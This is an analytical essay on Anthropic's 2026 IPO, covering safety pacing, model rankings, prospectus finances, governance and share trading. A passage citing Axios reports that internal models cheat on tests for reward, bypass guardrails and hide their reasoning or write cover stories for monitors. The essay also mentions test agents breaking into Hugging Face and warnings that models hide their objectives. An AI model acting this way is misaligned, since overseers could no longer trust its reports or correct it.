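A company about to sell shares is asking investors to pay for its future revenue. Anthropic's revenue depends on businesses believing that its models are the best, and OpenRouter's figures suggest that some developers change their minds within days. A finished model earns nothing while it waits for another round of safety tests, and the delay costs the company most just before it prices its shares. The company might still run every test it had planned but be less willing to add one when a result looks odd.

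In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a broader version of this argument five days before Opus 5.5 came out. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing an IPO and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He objected to letting the companies, and Amodei in particular, set the pace. Randall quotes the financial analyst Gil Luria, who doubted that investors would mind the calls for a slowdown, because neither company was offering to give up its listing, its computing power or its next model.

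One reply is that revenue pays for safety work and gives a careful company influence. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument, the "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up from November. When Anthropic adopts a safety practice and recruits choose it over competitors for that reason, the competitors start to copy the practice. Amodei thinks this works better if Anthropic is the leading company, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

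Anthropic did name safety research among the uses of the $65 billion it raised in May. But this reply would justify almost any profitable release. Judging it requires knowing how much of the extra revenue goes to safety, and in his September essay Amodei mentions only "a substantial fraction" of the company's efforts. Given Anthropic's $517 billion of computing contracts, most of the money probably doesn't go to safety.

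Others argue that restraint by one company lets its rivals take the lead. OpenAI, for example, took the weekly lead on OpenRouter within about two weeks of releasing Astra. But if the calmer investors were right about how slowly large companies change suppliers, Anthropic could have held Opus 5.5 back for a month or two without losing much business. The listing could have mattered, though, because investors were judging the company in those same weeks, and a delay that hardly affected long-term customers might still have lowered the share price.

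One could also defend the release of Opus 5.5 on the grounds that it didn't advance the frontier. Anthropic judged the model to be as good at AI research as Mythos 5.1, an existing restricted model, or slightly better. It also found no sustained doubling of its own pace of development that it could attribute to AI. If Opus 5.5 mostly made existing abilities cheaper, releasing it was compatible with Amodei's request.

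That defence is only partly convincing. In the same announcement, Anthropic called Opus 5.5 "the new leading model", and it reported that the model met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the system card. The general public had never had access to Mythos 5.1, so the models people could buy improved noticeably on 22 September, even if Anthropic's best internal model did not. Lower prices also bring in more users and more revenue, some of which pays for the next model.

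By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised. Amodei also proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

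### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

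The sources blamed two things. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, including by bypassing safety guardrails. Researchers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a cover story for whoever was monitoring them.

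Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more time for security work.

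Anthropic is right about internal use, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal tests, and a company can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. The delay Anthropic mentioned also sets a company back more than holding back a finished product does, but Anthropic didn't say how long it lasted.

The report gives some support to worries about commercial pressure, but less to the view that the listing is to blame. Mills's sources were anonymous and she didn't say how many came from each company, so we don't know what share of the staff agreed with them. More importantly, employees had the same debate at OpenAI, which had put off its own IPO. Competition between the two companies could create that pressure without a listing, although a listing might add to it.

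### The ranking in early December

In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in November, and it was already leading on the 17th, two days before the company's shares began trading. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was third with 60, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 57.

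These scores can't be compared with July's because Artificial Analysis changed the index in September, adding its long office projects and removing a science test that had become too easy. Opus 5.5's 59 is lower than the 61 Opus 5 had at launch, although Opus 5.5 is clearly the better model. Artificial Analysis (2026) then introduced version 5 on 27 October, with harder tests and 60% of the score based on private questions or answers. Opus 5.5 led that version at first with 58, one point ahead of the original GPT-6 Astra.

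Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were both listed at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic had cut Fable's rates by a fifth since version 5.1, and OpenAI had cut Astra's by the same proportion. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* still puts Fable's average cost at $26.54 per task, the highest of the 73 models it compared, and its average time at 44 minutes.

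Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reversed the top two in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranking GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. They called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive", but also found Astra bad at software engineering.

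## September to December 2026: the prospectus, investors' doubts and the Nasdaq debut

By September the press had been predicting an October listing for six months. Reports early that month put it in mid-October, and later there was talk of waiting until after the US midterm elections on 3 November. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November. Because of the delay, it had to show investors a weaker quarter than the one it had described to them in August.

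### Why October became November

By late September, Anthropic could no longer list in mid-October because it hadn't published its prospectus. The prospectus had to be public for 15 days before the roadshow began, and the roadshow lasted eight days, so the company would have had to publish by about 22 September to set a price on 15 October.

The document was ready, or nearly ready, soon afterwards. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Reuters had seen a copy by 2 October. If Anthropic had published it that week, it could have priced the shares in late October, just before the election, but it waited until 26 October. The SEC may still have been asking for changes, and its comment letters will eventually show whether it was. The election is also a plausible reason for the delay, because share prices can swing around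 an election and Anthropic had more at stake in Washington than most companies. It was fighting the Defense Department in court and had lost its best model in June because of a government letter.

The market didn't improve, if that was what Anthropic was waiting for. SpaceX's shares had traded poorly since June, and by early November technology shares generally were falling sharply.

The delay also meant that Anthropic had to sell its shares on weaker accounts. Under SEC rules, the accounts in a prospectus must be less than about 135 days old when the sale begins, so Anthropic could have relied on its June figures only until about 11 November. Those figures included a quarterly operating profit, the only one in the results it disclosed. In October it could have sold shares on them, perhaps with a preliminary estimate for the summer. By mid-November it had to publish its third-quarter results,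 which showed a loss, so any attempt to time the sale to flatter its accounts failed.

### Revenue and the summer slowdown

The first public version of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), left the price and the number of shares blank, and its accounts stopped at the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added results for July to September. Revenue for that quarter was $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the previous quarter.

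Anthropic's revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion in the second, an increase of 144%, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. It rose another 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | | | Loss of about $1.67 billion |
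| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic took in more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, which is extraordinary by any normal standard. But the amount of new revenue fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the drop in percentage growth was not just the effect of a larger base.

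Much of the slowdown seems to have come after July. Anthropic's run rate at the end of that month was $65 billion, or $5.4 billion a month. If July brought in about that much, August and September averaged $5.8 billion each, only 7% more. July may have brought in less, because a run rate can be based on only the latest weeks, and growth after July would then be slightly higher. Even so, it was far below the 11% to 18% a month between May and July.

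August and September were also the first two full months that Opus 5 was on sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown partly on the models, writing that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. He also mentions Fable's data retention, a claimed summer drop in AI use and OpenAI's impressive Astra. Astra came out on 3 September, so it can explain at most the last four weeks of this period.

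Opus 5 could also have slowed revenue growth by drawing customers away from Fable 5. It cost about a quarter less per task on the Intelligence Index, so a customer who switched and did the same work paid Anthropic less. The quarterly totals don't separate customers who left from those who moved to a cheaper model.

Some people accused Anthropic of hiding the quarter's results by leaving them out of the first filing. Mowshowitz rejects this, I think rightly, since the company had only 26 days to prepare the accounts.

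 Bloomberg had in any case already reported the quarter's revenue as $16.8 billion, slightly below the final figure.

### An operating loss and a much larger paper loss

Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter. The company blamed the resulting loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. But the quarter also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

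The adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, although adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars. The fall in this margin is better evidence that computing had become a burden, because the adjusted figure excludes both the donations and the shares given to staff.

Most of the $23.3 billion net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and little of it came from running Claude. If an investor lends $100 and is entitled to shares that are later worth $300, the company records a debt of $300 and a loss of $200, although it has paid nothing. Anthropic had borrowed heavily this way, so its reported losses grew as the company became more valuable.

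Changes in the value of such notes and similar instruments also account for about $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). They probably explain most of the $42 billion loss in 2025 that had looked alarming in August, since that year's operating loss was just over $8 billion.

Anthropic wanted more money for purchases it had committed to, though it wasn't running out of cash. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, partly because of when customers paid and when bills fell due. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

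### Long contracts for computing, short ones for customers

The amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Earlier counts were lower. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) gives at least $518 billion over the coming decade, 80% of which Anthropic can't cancel. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives as much as $750 billion, including leases for chips. The counts cover different contracts, so only some of the increase is new spending. One equipment lease will cost $125.2 billion over five years.

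Customers have promised Anthropic much less. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than it earned in that quarter.

Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools, but nobody has confirmed this. If the guess is right, the risk is greater than it appears from the percentages, because both tools also offer rivals' models and users can switch between them from a menu. Anthropic has since gained many more large customers. By the end of September, more than 1,900 had each spent at least $1 million over twelve months, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million.

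Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It is also building dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, to replace the expensive short-term computing. The new infrastructure adds to its commitments, though. Anthropic has to pay short-term prices if it orders too little capacity, as it did in the summer, and has to pay for idle machines if it orders too much.

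Anthropic's best argument is that it brings in more than two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. That was true in the second quarter, when computing cost 48% of revenue, but over the whole first half it brought in about $1.80 per dollar spent.

### Cheaper models and the need for new ones

A fall in token prices would undermine that calculation, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it might have to cut them. Price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts had already taken about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion, but would have grown by about $6 billion without them.

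Opus 5 probably contributed little to that $600 million, because Anthropic priced it the same as Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 was cheaper but went on sale only nine days before the quarter ended. Most of it presumably came from discounts and from other models, such as Fable 5.1, on which rereading stored text was cheaper.

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports one of the filing's few concrete product claims, that Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Anthropic had made the same claim when it launched Opus 5.5. At the lower cost, customers would have to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much revenue as before. The claim doesn't show how much Opus 5 earned.

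Anthropic's answer to falling prices is better models, and eventually models that build their own successors. Mowshowitz interprets this "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Weeks later, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which conflicts with this plan unless the limit applies to everyone.

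Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. The prospectus warns that a misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to detect misalignment. It also warns that models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure.

Reviewers disagreed about how frank the prospectus's risk disclosures were. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls them perhaps the wildest from any company going public. She quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe accident. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down and tried to sound like a normal company. The warnings are unusual for a prospectus but milder than what some of Anthropic's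 own staff say. Risk factors also protect a company from later lawsuits, so including a warning there is weak evidence of frankness.

### Washington as a business risk

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began when the company refused to agree to all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

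The reaction of commercial customers is a greater danger than the loss of federal contracts. The prospectus warns that these customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, whoever wins in court.

The prospectus also lists the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and warns that the government could take similar action again. The order did little visible damage to revenue, which grew 144% that quarter. A second one could be more expensive, because by the autumn more customers relied on Anthropic's strongest models. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, added another uncertainty by demanding information about privacy and product safety.

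*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors that its views on safety might attract "disproportionate regulatory action".

### Who controls the company

Buyers of the shares got very little say over those principles. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out several classes of stock:

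| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, with narrow exceptions |

Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August, which raised the question of who would control the company after it listed. The single Class F share settles this by letting the founders outvote everyone else on ordinary business, though it carries no right to profits. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

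As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can therefore defend delaying a profitable model, and disappointed shareholders can't vote the founders out.

This weakens the idea that a listing would force Anthropic to release models sooner, but shareholders have other ways to apply pressure. They can sell, and a lower share price would hurt staff, which matters to a company competing for researchers. Anthropic gave about 5,300 employees $2.2 billion in stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, an average of roughly $415,000 each.

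### Doubts before the sale

By the time the roadshow opened on 10 November, investors had reason to worry about Anthropic's slower growth, smaller margins and record spending commitments. The wider market was also in trouble. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, points to a leadership shake-up at Nvidia and a growing public backlash against data centres. On 5 November, Fortune had described the biggest sell-off in technology stocks since Covid, as investors began to expect an early end to the data-centre boom. Those doubts applied to Anthropic too, because it was raising money largely to pay for data centres.

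The price range of $70 to $78 a share allowed for some of the investors' doubts. It valued Anthropic at about $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion, based on the later valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share. In September, people close to the talks had mentioned a valuation of $2 trillion.

Demand was stronger than the original price range implied. Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares and set the price at $83. This raised $81 billion before the banks took up their option on more shares, compared with the $64 billion the smaller offering would have raised at the top of the range.

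Investors' doubts had lowered the valuation from what the sellers hoped for, but at $83 a share buyers were still paying about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue. Private investors had paid about 20 times the run rate in May, when Anthropic was growing much faster.

### Where the money went

Anthropic (2026) announced the price on 18 November and gave the banks an option to buy another 147 million shares, 15% of the offering. The banks bought them all, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares.

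| | Shares | At $83 each |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by Anthropic | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion |
| Sold by existing shareholders | 24 million | $2.0 billion |
| Whole IPO | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| Separate private sale | 313 million | $26.0 billion |

These amounts are before the banks' fees and other expenses. Existing shareholders sold about 2% of the shares in the offering, so nearly all the money went to Anthropic. The IPO raised more than SpaceX's, which brought in $86.2 billion, although SpaceX had listed at a higher valuation of $1.77 trillion.

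The $26 billion came from a private placement, a sale to chosen investors without a public offering. Anthropic sold Class N shares at the same $83 price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Together the two sales raised about $119.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $117.6 billion.

All seven buyers in the placement make chips or provide computing power, so their purchases, like the chipmakers' investments in May, are weak evidence that $83 was a fair price.

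Even $117.6 billion covers only about 13% of the commitments in the prospectus. The rest will have to come from customers, lenders or further share sales.

### Trading since the debut

The shares opened on 19 November at about $111, 34% above the offer price. The market briefly valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion, the same figure as in September. At that price, the shares Anthropic had just sold would have raised about $31 billion more, though nobody could have sold a billion shares at a price set by the day's first few trades.

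| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | About $111 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | About $97 | +17% |
| 20 November, morning low | $85.12 | +3% |
| 24 November, morning | Below $83 | Below the offer price |
| 3 December, close | About $121 | +46% |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | +50% |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% |

The two closing prices are estimates based on the next day's percentage falls. They imply that the shares had lost about half their opening gain by the end of the first day.

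Anthropic's shares began falling before the market opened the next morning. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported a 6% drop in early dealing and said the debut had failed to revive enthusiasm for AI companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) gives the low of $85.12 later that morning. The investment firm ARK, however, bought $90.8 million of the shares, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.

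By then, the banks had fully used their option to buy extra shares from Anthropic, after one good day of trading. This left them less able to support the price. In a typical offering, banks first sell more shares than the company has issued. If the price falls, they buy the extra shares in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy them from the company instead.

On 24 November the shares fell another 9%, to below the offer price. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports falls of 8% the same morning at CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI. Axios published its report on employees' fears about unreleased models the same day, but the similar falls at other companies suggest that the main cause was a decline across the sector. Canaccord, whose analysts thought the shares were worth $135, wasn't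 one of the banks that had sold them.

The shares then recovered, and by 2 December they had risen 34% in a week, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026), while the Nasdaq 100 index had gained only about 4% since 24 November. On 4 December they reached a record and then fell 7.8% from it, all within 17 minutes of the market's opening, based on prices in 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

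The small supply of shares is a more likely cause of the 46% rise over nine days than news about Anthropic's business. The IPO covered only about 6% of the company, and outsiders could hardly have learned enough about the business in that time to justify such a rise. If insiders agreed to the usual 180-day ban on selling, many more shares could reach the market in mid-May 2027.

A few good weeks after a listing are weak evidence of how a stock will perform, as SpaceX shows. On 5 August, less than two months after it listed, its shares fell nearly 13% in one session, wiping out $210 billion in value, 每日经济新闻 reported. Those figures imply that SpaceX was already worth less than at its IPO before that day's fall.

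Anthropic's debut had not persuaded OpenAI to list sooner, even though OpenAI's unfilled private round valued it at $1.25 trillion, well below Anthropic's market value. The debut probably made private stakes in OpenAI harder to sell, because investors who wanted a stake in a leading AI laboratory could now buy Anthropic's shares and sell them on any trading day.
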